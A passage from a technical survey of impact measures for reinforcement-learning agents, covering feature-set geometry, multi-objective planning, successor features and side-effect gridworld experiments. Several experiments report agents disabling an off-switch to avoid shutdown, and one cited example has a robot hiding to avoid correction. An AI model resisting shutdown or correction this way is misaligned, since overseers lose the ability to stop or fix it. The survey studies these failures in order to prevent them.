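To allow negative weights, Syed and Schapire suggest including a negated copy of each feature whose sign is uncertain, which permits any weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. For the box [−1,1]^d, the weight player can use online gradient descent, which adds a small multiple of z − v to the weights in each round and clips any weight that leaves the box. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation* (Sengupta, Liu and colleagues, 2026) quotes the standard bound for this method, an error of at most 2d/√T in normalized values after T rounds. With 20 features,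 the ℓ1 distance can be as large as 20, and reaching an error of 1 takes up to 1,600 rounds.

### Searching for the worst lost option

Both algorithms measure the distance from one chosen z, but the worst-case loss is the largest distance over all z in F, the set of feature vectors achievable without the action. A natural heuristic is to alternate between planning without the action and finding the nearest point in G = F(s′), the set achievable after it.

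1. For the current weights w, find the best policy without the action, and let x be its feature expectation.
2. Find the point y of G nearest to x.
3. Replace w with a witness reward for the distance from x to G, which for Euclidean distance is (x − y)/‖x − y‖. Return to step 1.

The loss never decreases. Write ℓ(w) = h_F(w) − h_G(w) for the loss under w, D(x) for the distance from x to G, and w⁺ for the new weights. By the minimax formula, D(x) is the largest value of u·x − h_G(u) over all allowed weights u, and w⁺ attains it. Since the old weights are also allowed,

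ℓ(w) = w·x − h_G(w) ≤ D(x) = w⁺·x − h_G(w⁺) ≤ h_F(w⁺) − h_G(w⁺) = ℓ(w⁺).

The last inequality holds because the agent may have had an even better policy than x under the new weights. If the planner returns deterministic policies, there are finitely many possible x, so the loss stops increasing after finitely many rounds. (If x is in G, the distance is zero and step 3 gives no direction, so the designer has to start again with other weights.)

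However, the search can stop too early. Suppose the only feature is noise. Without the action, the robot can produce any total from 0 to 10, and with it any total from 1 to 7. If the search starts from a weight of −1, the best policy without the action makes no noise, the nearest total with the action is 1, and the new weight is again −1. The search therefore stops and returns a loss of 1, although a weight of +1 gives a loss of 3. The weight −1 is a local maximum because small changes to it do not increase the loss. Such local maxima occur because D is a convex function of x, and can therefore have local maxima at several corners of a polytope.

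Ties can also stop the search too early. In the battery example, suppose the search starts with a positive weight on the plants and an equal negative weight on the mail. Without the action, the best policy is to water the plants only, at (1,0). The nearest point in G is (0.8,0), so the loss is 0.2 and the new weights are (1,0). Doing both errands is now as good as only watering the plants, because the mail has no weight. If the planner returns the plants-only policy again, the search stops at 0.2. If it returns the policy that does both errands, the next round finds the true worst case of 0.984. Adding a small random amount to the weights would break the tie.

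Starting from many different weights makes a large loss easier to find, but every result is only a lower bound. Since the general problem is NP-hard, no practical number of restarts can guarantee finding the maximum in every case.

Regan and Boutilier (2012) describe a similar search in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*. They look for the reward under which a fixed policy loses the most compared with the optimum. They mention alternating between finding the best policy for a reward and the worst reward for a policy, but chose a different approximation, which performed as well in practice. An impact measure also needs the nearest-point step, because the agent can change its policy after the action.

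### Approximate planners

The analysis so far assumes that the planner finds an optimal policy. Suppose instead that its policy is always within δ of optimal for weights of length 1. A suboptimal policy without the action understates the attainable value, so the computed loss may be too small but is still a valid lower bound. A suboptimal policy after the action makes the loss look too large, so the designer has to subtract δ from the lower bound. An agent with little practice in the states after the action could therefore seem to have lost options that it has not learned to use. The upper bound on the distance from z remains valid because y is still achievable.

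In the alternating search, the true loss can now decrease from one round to the next by at most δ plus the error in the nearest-point step, so the designer should keep the weights with the largest certified loss. For the projection algorithm, *Frank-Wolfe Style Algorithms for Large Scale Optimization* (2018) shows that solving each linear problem only to within a suitable tolerance preserves the rate of convergence up to a constant. Syed and Schapire's bound includes the planner's error plus twice any error in the feature expectations.

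If the designer estimates z from simulated runs, the error in that estimate also carries over to the distance. Abbeel and Ng's bound requires about 26,700 runs to estimate 20 normalized features to within a Euclidean distance of 0.05 with 95 percent confidence.

### Experiments and later methods

The original experiments tested imitation and did not measure side effects. Abbeel and Ng used a 128×128 gridworld with 64 features, one for each block of cells, where 30 percent of moves went in a random direction. Their algorithm came close to the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than methods that copied the expert's actions. In a driving simulator, they demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, ran the algorithm for 30 rounds per style, and picked a policy by inspection. The learner reproduced every style, including one in which the driver tried to hit other cars.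 In that style, the learner's collision feature averaged 0.133, compared with the demonstrator's 0.117.

Syed and Schapire gave their driving learner the correct sign of each feature. When the expert drove slowly, had 2.23 collisions per second and often left the road, the projection algorithm reproduced this behavior. Their algorithm instead drove at medium speed, had no collisions and stayed on the road, because nonnegative weights penalize the learner only where it falls short of the expert.

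Feature matching is still standard material in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), and *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on Syed and Schapire's game. Larger applications replace the exact planner with a neural network. Sengupta and colleagues use deep Q-learning as the planner in a similar game, which they test in warehouse simulations. They warn that a mixture of policies can satisfy a constraint on average while each policy violates it, for example if one veers into danger on the left and another on the right. Similarly, a small distance to z means the agent can closely match z on average, but individual runs may look nothing like it.

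Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, avoid solving a full planning problem in every round. They learn the successor features of the current policy, use the difference from the expert's features as the reward weights, and adjust the policy slightly in that direction. With a single demonstration for each of 10 simulated control tasks, their method scored 16 percent higher on average than its competitors. It could greatly reduce the computation needed for the nearest-point step, since any policy it finds gives an upper bound on the distance from z. Certifying a witness reward would still require a separate planning run, because the lower bound depends on the best policy after the action. Jain and colleagues also learn the features during training. An impact measure would have to keep them fixed, because otherwise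 the class of rewards would change while the designer was measuring the loss.

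## Computing whole feature sets with multi-objective planning and successor features

With apprenticeship learning, the designer has to guess which lost option is furthest from the options that remain. With complete lists of the corners of both feature sets, the designer can check every corner instead of guessing. Multi-objective planning algorithms can produce these lists by treating each feature as a separate objective and looking for every policy that is optimal under some weighting. For larger problems, methods based on successor features build a library of policies and combine them, but the library usually covers only part of a feature set.

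### A recursion for all states at once

Since the agent can choose its first action at random, F(s) consists of all weighted averages of points from the action sets F(s,a):

F(s) = conv ⋃_a [ φ(s,a) + γ · Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) · F(s′) ],

where conv stands for the convex hull. Barrett and Narayanan (2008), in *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria*, turned this recursion into an algorithm, convex hull value iteration. It starts with an arbitrary set for each state and applies the right-hand side again and again until the sets stop changing. According to *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014), it closely resembles an older algorithm for problems where the agent sees only part of the state. Brantley and colleagues use the same recursion and call its result a successor feature set.

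One application of the recursion, called a backup, can be done by hand. Suppose the robot from the room with the vase is in the hallway outside, with γ = 0.9 and values multiplied by 1 − γ. It can walk in safely or rush in with a parcel. Rushing in counts as one unit of work but breaks the vase with probability ½. The first coordinate is work and the second is flowers. The feature set inside the room is the triangle with corners (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1) if the vase is whole, and the segment from (0,0) to (1.2,0) if it is broken.

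Walking only delays everything by one step, so its set is the triangle multiplied by 0.9, with corners (0,0), (0.9,0) and (0,0.9). For rushing, we halve the triangle and the segment and add every corner of one to every corner of the other. This gives six points, and the corners of their hull are (0,0), (1.1,0), (0.6,0.5) and (0,0.5). Multiplying by 0.9 and adding 0.1 for the parcel gives (0.1,0), (1.09,0), (0.64,0.45) and (0.1,0.45). The hull of both sets together has the corners

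(0,0), (1.09,0), (0.64,0.45) and (0,0.9).

The corner (0.64,0.45) comes from a policy that rushes in, tends the flowers if the vase has survived, and works otherwise. This policy is best when a unit of work is worth between 0.70 and 1 times as much as a unit of flowers. The backup also gives the impact of rushing. With walking as the baseline and weights in [−1,1]², the worst-case loss is 0.55, the ℓ1 distance from (0,0.9) to (0.1,0.45).

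Support functions turn Minkowski sums into ordinary sums and convex hulls into maxima, so for any fixed weight vector w, each round of the recursion is value iteration for the reward w·φ. Barrett and Narayanan prove their algorithm correct in this way. If the current estimates of attainable value are wrong by at most ε, the next ones are wrong by at most γε, since the estimates enter only through the discounted future. This holds for every w, and the Hausdorff distance is the largest error over all w, so the distance to the true sets shrinks to at most γ times its previous value each round. Reducing it to 1 percent of its initial size takes at most 44 rounds at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99.

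The number of corners is a bigger obstacle than the number of rounds. Adding two sets with n corners each can take on the order of n^(2⌊d/2⌋) steps, where ⌊d/2⌋ is half the number of features, rounded down. For 100 corners, that is 10⁸ steps with four features and 10²⁰ with ten. Barrett and Narayanan considered the method manageable with about five features or fewer, and suggested two ways to save time. Each weight whose sign the designer knows makes part of the hull irrelevant, which halves the work on average. The algorithm can also store a short proof of each point's status, such as a direction in which the point is best. In the next round it checks these proofs and rebuilds the hull only if one fails.

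They tested the algorithm on a small game with γ = 0.9, in which an agent brings two kinds of resources back to its base and can be attacked on two of the squares. The reward had three components, and six policies were each optimal for some choice of nonnegative weights. They left out negative weights because the resulting policies are useless in the game. An impact measure may need those policies, as in the noisy machine example, where the whole loss came from a negative weight on noise.

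### Errors when the algorithm keeps only some points

An exact successor feature set can grow faster than exponentially with the number of steps. Brantley and colleagues therefore chose 50, 100 or 175 random directions in advance for their experiments and kept only the most extreme point in each direction after every backup. All tests used γ = 0.9. In mountain-car, where an agent accelerates a car left or right, they divided positions and velocities into a 12×12 mesh and used nine features, each peaking at a different combination of position and velocity. Their other environment was an 18×18 gridworld with the agent's two coordinates as features. They ran it with full observation and in a version where 5 percent of moves and 5 percent of observations were replaced by random neighboring squares.

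They measured the error as how far one more backup would move the set in a given direction. This error leveled off above zero in random directions that the algorithm had not optimized for. Storing more points reduced it. The error was larger with nine features than with two, and larger when the agent saw less of the state. The environments with two and nine features also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of features. But one would expect a larger error with more features, because a fixed number of directions covers nine dimensions much more thinly than two. This is a serious weakness for an impact measure, because the reward with the largest loss may lie between the chosen directions.

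Discarding points also invalidates the convergence proof, since two nearly identical sets can have very different hulls once most of their points are gone. Brantley and colleagues still observed rapid convergence, and they prove a weaker result for problems where the agent can always stop or idle safely. The computation then starts from the safe policy's features and, in each direction, keeps the more extreme of the old and new points. Every point belongs to a policy the agent can carry out, and the sets can only grow, so they converge to a subset of the true feature set. If one exact backup would move the final set by at most ε, the true set lies within ε/(1 − γ) of it. At γ = 0.9, a movement of at most 0.01 guarantees an error of at most 0.1.

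### Optimistic linear support

To judge a single action, the designer needs only two feature sets, and a planner that handles one reward at a time can find their corners. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2022) builds on an algorithm by Roijers and colleagues that chooses which rewards to plan for. The algorithm is designed to find a convex coverage set, a set of policies that contains an optimal one for every weighting of the features in which the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1.

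1. Plan for each reward that puts all its weight on one feature.
2. Take the convex hull of the feature expectations found so far. Its support function is a lower bound on attainable value. Find the corner weights, which are the points where the regions of weights with different best known policies meet.
3. At each corner weight w, compute an upper bound by maximizing w·y subject to w_i·y ≤ V_{w_i}(s) for every weight vector w_i that the planner has already solved.
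4. Plan for the corner weight with the largest difference between the two bounds. If the result is a new feature expectation, add it and return to step 2. Stop when no unsolved corner weight is left, or when the largest difference is below a chosen ε.

In an example from Barrett and Narayanan, a guinea pig in a maze can eat one of four stashes per run, containing hay and carrot in amounts (1,0), (0,1), (0.6,0.6) and (0.7,0.4). The stash with (0.7,0.4) is never the best choice, because going to (1,0) a quarter of the time and to (0.6,0.6) otherwise gives (0.7,0.45) on average.

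| Weights (hay, carrot) | Lower bound before planning | Upper bound before planning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | – | – | Finds (1,0) |
| (0, 1) | – | – | Finds (0,1) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1 | Finds (0.6,0.6), value 0.6 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.6 | 0.68 | Nothing better |
| (0.4, 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.68 | Nothing better |

After five planning runs, the algorithm has the complete set. It only needs to check corner weights because the best known value is linear between them, while the true attainable value is convex. Their difference is therefore convex and reaches its maximum at a corner weight, as Cheng proved in 1988. The number of planning runs is at most proportional to the number of policies in the coverage set plus the number of corner weights. Both numbers can grow exponentially with the number of features.

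Alegre and colleagues justify their restriction on the weights by noting that rescaling a reward leaves its optimal policies unchanged. But rescaling cannot change a weight's sign, so the algorithm never searches for policies that are optimal only under negative weights. To include them, the designer can add a negated copy of each feature, as Syed and Schapire do in their game.

One run of the algorithm can cover both situations in an impact problem if a fair coin decides whether the process starts after the action or after the no-op. A policy that is optimal for this process under some w is optimal under w from both starting points, because it can choose actions based on the current state. A complete coverage set for this process is therefore complete for each situation. If the algorithm stops early with an average error of at most ε, the error in each situation is at most 2ε.

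### Combining the policies in a library

Because successor features make it easy to evaluate a policy under a new reward, an agent can also use them to combine several policies. Under generalized policy improvement, which Barreto and colleagues introduced together with successor features, the agent has policies π₁, …, π_n and in each state takes an action that attains

max over a, max over i, of ψ^{π_i}(s,a)·w.

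The resulting policy is at least as good as every policy in the library, from every state. At each step the agent could continue with the library policy that looks best, and it takes a different action only if that action's expected return is at least as high.

In the two-errand example, this can double the value earned. Suppose the library has one policy that waters the plants and then idles, and another that fetches the mail and then idles. With a full battery, no discounting and weights (1,1), each policy earns 1. After the robot has watered the plants, the plants policy would earn nothing more, but the mail policy would still earn 1, so the robot switches to it. It earns 2 in total, the best possible result, although neither policy does both errands.

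Alegre and colleagues use optimistic linear support to choose which policies to learn, and generalized policy improvement to combine them. They prove that the combination is optimal for every allowed weighting once the library is a convex coverage set. For an incomplete library of optimal policies, with values multiplied by 1 − γ, the shortfall under weights w is at most

2 · φ_max · min over i of ‖w − w_i‖,

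where φ_max is the greatest length of a one-step feature vector and w_i are the weights for which the agent learned its policies. If φ_max is 1, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.1 in this way requires a learned weight vector within 0.05 of every allowed one, which becomes impractical as the number of features increases.

The experiments suggest that far fewer policies are often enough. In Deep Sea Treasure, an agent steers a submarine on a 10×11 grid, and the two features are the treasure's value and the time taken. After learning three policies, the agent could reproduce the entire convex coverage set by combining them. Four Room has three features, one for each type of object in a set of connected rooms, and the method improved with every policy it learned. Reacher has four features, which measure how close a simulated robot arm is to each of four targets, and neural networks estimate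 the successor features. The method solved this task with five policies, while competing methods had not matched it after 15.

Alegre and colleagues scored the libraries by average return over random nonnegative weights, and in some tests by hypervolume, the volume of the region of outcomes that the library matches or exceeds. Both scores can be high even if the library misses the one corner that determines the worst-case loss. The number of policies needed in these tests is therefore encouraging but doesn't show how many an impact measure would need.

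### Policy sets for the worst-case reward

*Discovering a Set of Policies for the Worst Case Reward* (Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) does optimize for a worst case. The agent learns a set of policies before it knows the reward, then uses whichever policy is best for that reward. The goal is to maximize this policy's value under the least favorable weights of length at most 1. In each round, the algorithm finds the weights under which the current set does worst, learns an optimal policy for them, and adds it to the set. Zahavy and colleagues prove that the worst-case value strictly increases in every round until no single additional policy can improve it.

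By the minimax formula, this worst-case value is minus the distance from the origin to the convex hull of the feature expectations found so far:

min over ‖w‖ ≤ 1, max over i, of w·ψ_i = − min { ‖y‖ : y ∈ conv{ψ₁, …, ψ_n} }.

The algorithm is thus a nearest-point search like the ones in apprenticeship learning. Its target is the origin, and it computes a new best mixture of all the policies in each round. It stops when it finds the point of the feature set nearest to the origin, so it may find only a few of the set's corners. To measure impact, the designer would subtract a lost option z from every ψ_i, and the search would then give the distance from z to the remaining options.

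In Zahavy and colleagues' 10×10 gridworld, the agent collects four types of items, and a fifth feature records squares without an item. Although the algorithm optimizes for the worst case, it also did well on average over 500 random rewards. It reached an average value of 0.1 with four policies, while training on one feature at a time needed seven and training on random rewards needed nine. In simulated bodies such as a walker and a fish, with 3 to 24 features, worst-case performance improved as policies were added.

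Alegre and colleagues compared this algorithm with theirs, and the results fit the geometry. In Four Room, it was ahead for the first five policies but then stopped at a suboptimal set. In Deep Sea Treasure, it learned nothing new after solving the task with the lowest optimal value. An action need not cause a large loss under a reward with a low attainable value. If every policy earns little under some weights both before and after the action, those weights determine the worst-case value but contribute nothing to the loss.

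### Bracketing the worst-case loss

Suppose the designer has an inner and an outer approximation of both F, the feature set without the action, and G, the set with it, so that F⁻ ⊆ F ⊆ F⁺ and G⁻ ⊆ G ⊆ G⁺. A larger set has a support function that is at least as large in every direction, and therefore

h_{F⁻}(w) − h_{G⁺}(w) ≤ h_F(w) − h_G(w) ≤ h_{F⁺}(w) − h_{G⁻}(w).

Taking the maximum over w in each part gives

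L_W(F⁻→G⁺) ≤ L_W(F→G) ≤ L_W(F⁺→G⁻).

Suppose that, for every allowed w, the support functions of F⁺ and F⁻ differ by at most ε_F and those of G⁺ and G⁻ differ by at most ε_G. Then the two bounds differ by at most ε_F + ε_G.

Optimistic linear support produces both an inner and an outer approximation. The inner one is the convex hull of the feature expectations found so far, and the outer one is defined by the inequalities w_i·y ≤ V_{w_i}(s) from step 3. The difference between their support functions is largest at a corner weight, so the stopping rule controls ε_F and ε_G.

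In the battery example, suppose the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, so the true worst-case loss is 0.5. The designer first plans for the plants alone and for the mail alone, each with a full battery and with a drained one. Each plan has a value of 1. Because the other errand has zero weight, the planner may return policies that do only one errand, even with a full battery. The inner sets for both battery levels then have (1,0) and (0,1) as their best points, and both outer sets include (1,1).

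| Rewards planned for in both situations | Lower bound on loss | Upper bound on loss | Loss from comparing inner sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) and (0,1) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The same and (½,½) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

After four planning runs, the loss could be anything from 0 to 0.5, and two more runs determine it. Judged by the inner sets alone, the drained battery would have appeared harmless after the first four runs.

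Comparing two inner sets can also create a loss that does not exist. The error for a given w is

[h_{F⁻}(w) − h_{G⁻}(w)] − [h_F(w) − h_G(w)] = [h_G(w) − h_{G⁻}(w)] − [h_F(w) − h_{F⁻}(w)].

Policies missing from G⁻ raise the estimated loss, while policies missing from F⁻ lower it. Suppose a harmless action moves the robot into the next room. If the library has a policy that does both errands from the old room, but each policy that works from the new room does only one, the estimated loss is 0.5 even though the true loss is zero. Generalized policy improvement can enlarge both inner sets without further learning, but it may enlarge one more than the other, so the estimate can still be too high or too low.

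The lower bound is easier to compute than the upper bound. For the lower bound, F⁻ is a list of corners and G⁺ is a list of inequalities, so one linear program per corner is enough when the weights lie in a box. The upper bound requires the corners of F⁺, but the algorithm represents F⁺ only by inequalities, and this kind of problem is NP-hard in general. *Flexible Decomposition Algorithms for Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Problems* (2013) describes a related search, which chooses the next policy where the gap between an upper and a lower hull of values is greatest. It has the same difficulty, since the hull of m points in d dimensions can have on the order of m^⌊d/2⌋ faces. With 100 points, that is about 10,000 faces in four dimensions and 10 billion in ten.

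The outer sets are valid only if the planner is optimal. If the planner can fall short of the optimum by δ, its result understates V_{w_i}(s), and the inequality w_i·y ≤ V_{w_i}(s) may exclude outcomes that the agent can achieve. The designer then has to add δ to the right-hand side. When a neural network has learned the policy, δ is usually unknown, so the library gives only an inner set. If the network also estimates the successor features, even that set may contain points that no policy achieves.

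### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent algorithms are designed to use fewer planning runs or store fewer policies. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) presents an algorithm that plans only once and then moves from corner to corner. The paper proves that, for almost all transition probabilities and rewards, the policies at neighboring corners differ in a single state. At each corner, the algorithm therefore evaluates every policy that differs from the current one in one state. With 1,000 states and 5 actions, this takes 4,000 evaluations per corner.

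In tests with three objectives and five or eight states, the method found the complete Pareto front, the set of outcomes that the agent cannot improve in one objective without losing in another. Tests with four objectives and the same numbers of states compared it with optimistic linear support, whose running time rose significantly as the problems grew. The Pareto front omits corners that are optimal only under negative weights, but a designer could find them with the theorem about neighboring policies, which covers the whole boundary. The qualifier "almost all" may be a problem, because symmetrical gridworlds with many equal rewards can be among the exceptions.

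Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025) reduce the size of the library in *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard*. Under ordinary generalized policy improvement, the agent uses the same weights w in every state. With an option keyboard, it learns to change the weights from state to state, which lets it produce more behaviors from the same policies. Their algorithm finds a library that is enough to solve every task with nonnegative linear weights and is never larger than the convex coverage set. Its advantage over competing methods grew with the number of features. The agent must also learn the rule for changing the weights, although this is often easier than learning a policy from scratch.

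Other work trains one neural network for all weightings. In *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hung and colleagues (2026) start from a method that prepares an agent for arbitrary reward functions. They then steer its exploration toward weighted sums of the given objectives. They tested it on simulated walking and running tasks with two to five objectives, using 3 million steps of experience per task. On every task, its average return and hypervolume were the best or close to the best among the methods compared, which included the 2022 method of Alegre and colleagues. The two strongest competitors did well with two objectives but fell behind on tasks with three and five. A version trained on two objectives transferred to tasks with three and four without retraining.

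Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) object in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* that linear weights recover only the corners of the Pareto front. In a problem with two objectives and four states, their nonlinear weighting also found the points in between. On eight larger tasks with discrete actions, its average hypervolume rank was the best of six methods, at 1.75 compared with 4.25 for linear weights. This advantage matters less for the worst-case loss, which depends only on the corners.

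Chen et al. and Kubo et al. evaluate their networks by the returns the learned policies achieve. These returns describe inner sets, so a designer using such a network to measure impact would still need a separate upper bound on attainable value for each situation.

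## Gridworld experiments with sampled rewards, and what sampling can miss

Even the best algorithms need many planning runs to compute a whole feature set. In experiments on side effects, designers have reduced the computation by drawing a few reward functions at random and penalizing the agent for changing the attainable values under them. This worked well in small environments, but a random sample estimates an average over rewards, which can be close to zero when the worst-case loss is large.

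### Five gridworlds and an ablation

Turner and colleagues first tested attainable utility preservation (AUP) in five gridworlds, each with one side effect to avoid. In Options, the shortest path to the goal pushes a crate permanently into a corner. In Damage, the agent can bump into a person pacing across its path. In Correction, the episode ends after two steps unless the agent disables an off-switch, which it should leave alone. In Offset, the agent rescues a vase from a conveyor belt and should not put it back. In Interference, the agent should reach its goal without stopping a pallet that is moving toward a person. The agent received a reward of 1 for completing its task, and a hidden score subtracted 2 if it caused the side effect.

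For each trial, Turner and colleagues drew 30 auxiliary rewards by giving every state a random number between 0 and 1, so the rewards contained no information about crates or people. The basic agent learned its task and the 30 Q-functions by trial and error over 6,000 episodes, choosing its actions at random in the first 4,000. It avoided the side effect and completed the task in every gridworld except Correction. In Options, five random rewards were enough. The researchers take this as evidence that attainable values are correlated across rewards. They argue that otherwise a designer would have to draw an enormous number of rewards before finding one that resembled "don't have side effects".

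The agent failed Correction because AUP compares each action with a single step of doing nothing. An agent that waits one step can still disable the switch on the next, so waiting hardly lowers its attainable values. If the auxiliary reward is 1 for each step the agent is switched on, Turner and colleagues calculate a penalty of 1 for disabling the switch immediately. Comparing with actual shutdown would give a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at their discount factor of 0.996. The distance between F(s,a) and F(s,no-op) has the same problem, because F(s,no-op) includes plans that disable the switch one step later.

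The other AUP agents therefore used a perfect model of the environment to plan nine steps ahead, and compared attainable values after a series of no-ops. An ablation study changed one design choice at a time.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with planning | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP without a model | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
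| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Relative reachability uses one reward per state instead of a random list, but it also differed from AUP in its baseline and in counting only losses. Turner and colleagues expect it to pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and absolute value. The table is therefore evidence about baselines and absolute values, and gives no reason to prefer 30 random rewards to a complete list of states.

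The results also depended on the penalty weight λ, which was 0.67 by default. Reaching the goal ended the episode, which reduced every auxiliary value to zero and made the scaled penalty exactly λ. The agent's net reward for finishing was therefore 1 − λ, and it never finished when λ was above 1. When λ was small, the agent caused the side effect in Options.

### Penalizing losses or all changes

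When AUP penalized only losses in attainable value, it failed only one test that full AUP passed, Correction. This fits Turner and colleagues' argument for penalizing the absolute change, since disabling the off-switch raises attainable values and lowers none.

Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern in their study of relative reachability. With the inaction baseline, agents using either relative reachability or AUP disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses, and left it alone when the penalty counted all changes. But the result depends on how the designer models shutdown and which baseline they choose. With the starting state as the baseline, agents left the switch alone under every version of the penalty, probably because disabling it is irreversible. The two kinds of penalty also did not differ in another gridworld, where an interruption leaves the agent stuck in place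 without ending the episode.

Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing gains can impede desirable changes more than penalizing losses does. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs a chemical plant and discovers a free way to capture carbon dioxide. The agent should use it, but an impact penalty encourages the agent to leave things as they are.

A designer could instead protect the off-switch separately. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses one utility function for access to the switch and another for reversibility, which resembles AUP. The agent ranks its utilities in strict order, with its ordinary task last. The impact penalty then no longer has to prevent the agent from disabling the switch, but it could still help against forms of resistance the designer did not list. In Turner and colleagues' example, a robot avoids correction by hiding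 in the factory.

The worst-case change is the larger of two one-sided distances, the largest loss and the largest gain, so a designer who computes it has both. The designer can then set a strict limit on losses and a looser one on gains, which seems better than treating them equally or ignoring gains.

A more recent experiment shows that a penalty counting only losses is enough to prevent ordinary damage but can also discourage a rescue. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, trained agents that could smash vats to shorten their route. The penalty counted losses of attainable value under random rewards. In the simplest gridworld, it raised the share of vats left intact from 4 percent to 99.5 percent.

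In a second gridworld, a person was trapped in the vat. The agent without a penalty freed the person in 98.7 percent of episodes, but only because the vat was on its shortest path. With the penalty, it freed the person in 0.3 percent of episodes. Tong and colleagues then added an incentive based on the value of the trapped person's situation, which they estimated with the same random rewards, and the rate rose to 99.8 percent.

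### Sampling future tasks

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) derives a similar measure from the idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards. Each possible future task is to reach a particular state, and every state is equally likely to be the goal. The agent receives extra reward for its average attainable value over these tasks.

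In its simplest form, this reward has the same flaw as the starting-state baseline: the agent gains by taking the sushi off the conveyor belt before the customer can eat it. To remove this incentive, Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent with an imaginary one that has done nothing since the start. The agent gets credit for a task only once both have completed it. In a deterministic environment, this makes the credit for task i

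min( V_i(current state), V_i(baseline state) ),

where V_i is the attainable value for that task. Options that exist only because of the agent's actions earn nothing, so the measure penalizes losses alone and creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

The experiments estimated the average from ten sampled tasks. The table shows interferences (in Sushi) or side effects (elsewhere) per episode. In the last two columns, the agent collects two or three coins and should not push boxes where it cannot recover them.

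| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| The same, with a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method ran out of memory in the gridworld with three coins. The neural network could handle that gridworld, but the agent still caused about a third as many side effects as an agent with no extra reward.

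AUP uses the same list of rewards throughout training, whereas this algorithm draws new tasks at every step, so no task is permanently excluded. But in an environment with 10,000 states, each task contributes only 1/10,000 of the average.

Krakovna and colleagues expect tasks with a single goal state to be enough, because an agent that can do two simple tasks can often do a task that combines them. The robot with the drained battery is an exception, since it can do either errand but not both. If each state records which errands the robot has done, "both done" is itself a goal state, so the average over all goal states includes the loss, but a sample of ten could easily leave that goal out.

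### SafeLife: one random reward in a large environment

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* moved AUP from gridworlds with dozens of states to SafeLife, a game with billions. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, where cells on a grid live or die depending on how many neighbors are alive. The agent earns reward for building gray patterns or removing red ones. The side-effect score measures how much the green cells at the end of an episode differ from how they would have been without the agent.

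The agent could not have learned from a reward that gave every state a random number, so the researchers used a neural network that compresses each observation into one number. They trained the network on 100,000 images from random exploration, without any information about green cells, and used its output as the only auxiliary reward. The agent then learned the Q-function for this reward over a million steps and trained on its task with the penalty for 3.9 million steps. The table compares this agent with one trained by the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

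| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns, random new cells | 39% | 111% |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About equal |

These results varied with the randomly generated levels. In a separate test of different settings on the easy building task, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* reports that the penalized agent caused just over half as many side effects as the unpenalized agent, compared with 28 percent in the earlier result. A cruder auxiliary reward, a random weighted sum of the pixels in a reduced image, worked well only in the task with random new cells, where it cut side effects by 48 percent.

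The researchers tried one, two, four and eight auxiliary rewards, and were surprised that the agent did poorly with four or eight. A sample of eight should give a better estimate of the average change than a sample of one, so something other than sampling error must have limited the agent. Poorly learned Q-functions are a plausible cause, because rewards based on a more detailed compression of the image were harder to learn and tended to lead to more side effects.

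The researchers suggest that one reward was enough because destroying patterns lowers attainable value under many rewards at once. They also consider that the penalty may help the agent learn its task by giving it extra feedback, and the agent did learn faster once the penalty began. Under either explanation, the score measures only how much the agent disturbs green cells, so it cannot show how many other possible goals the agent preserved.

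### Tests under 1,000 held-out rewards

The most direct test of whether AUP preserves attainable value comes from *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, where Turner and colleagues scored agents under rewards that neither agent had seen. An agent pursues its original task for ten steps, then learns the correct reward R and follows an optimal policy for it. Its score is

Σ γ^i · R(s_i), summed over the first ten steps, plus γ^10 · V_R(s_10).

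The experiment compared an AUP agent that had 20 random auxiliary rewards with an agent that optimized only the original task. Each of the 1,000 held-out rewards again gave every state a random number between 0 and 1.

| Gridworld | Rewards for which AUP scored higher | Mean advantage | Median advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | 780 of 1,000 | 15.59 | 10.27 |
| Damage | 493 of 1,000 | 1.22 | −0.03 |

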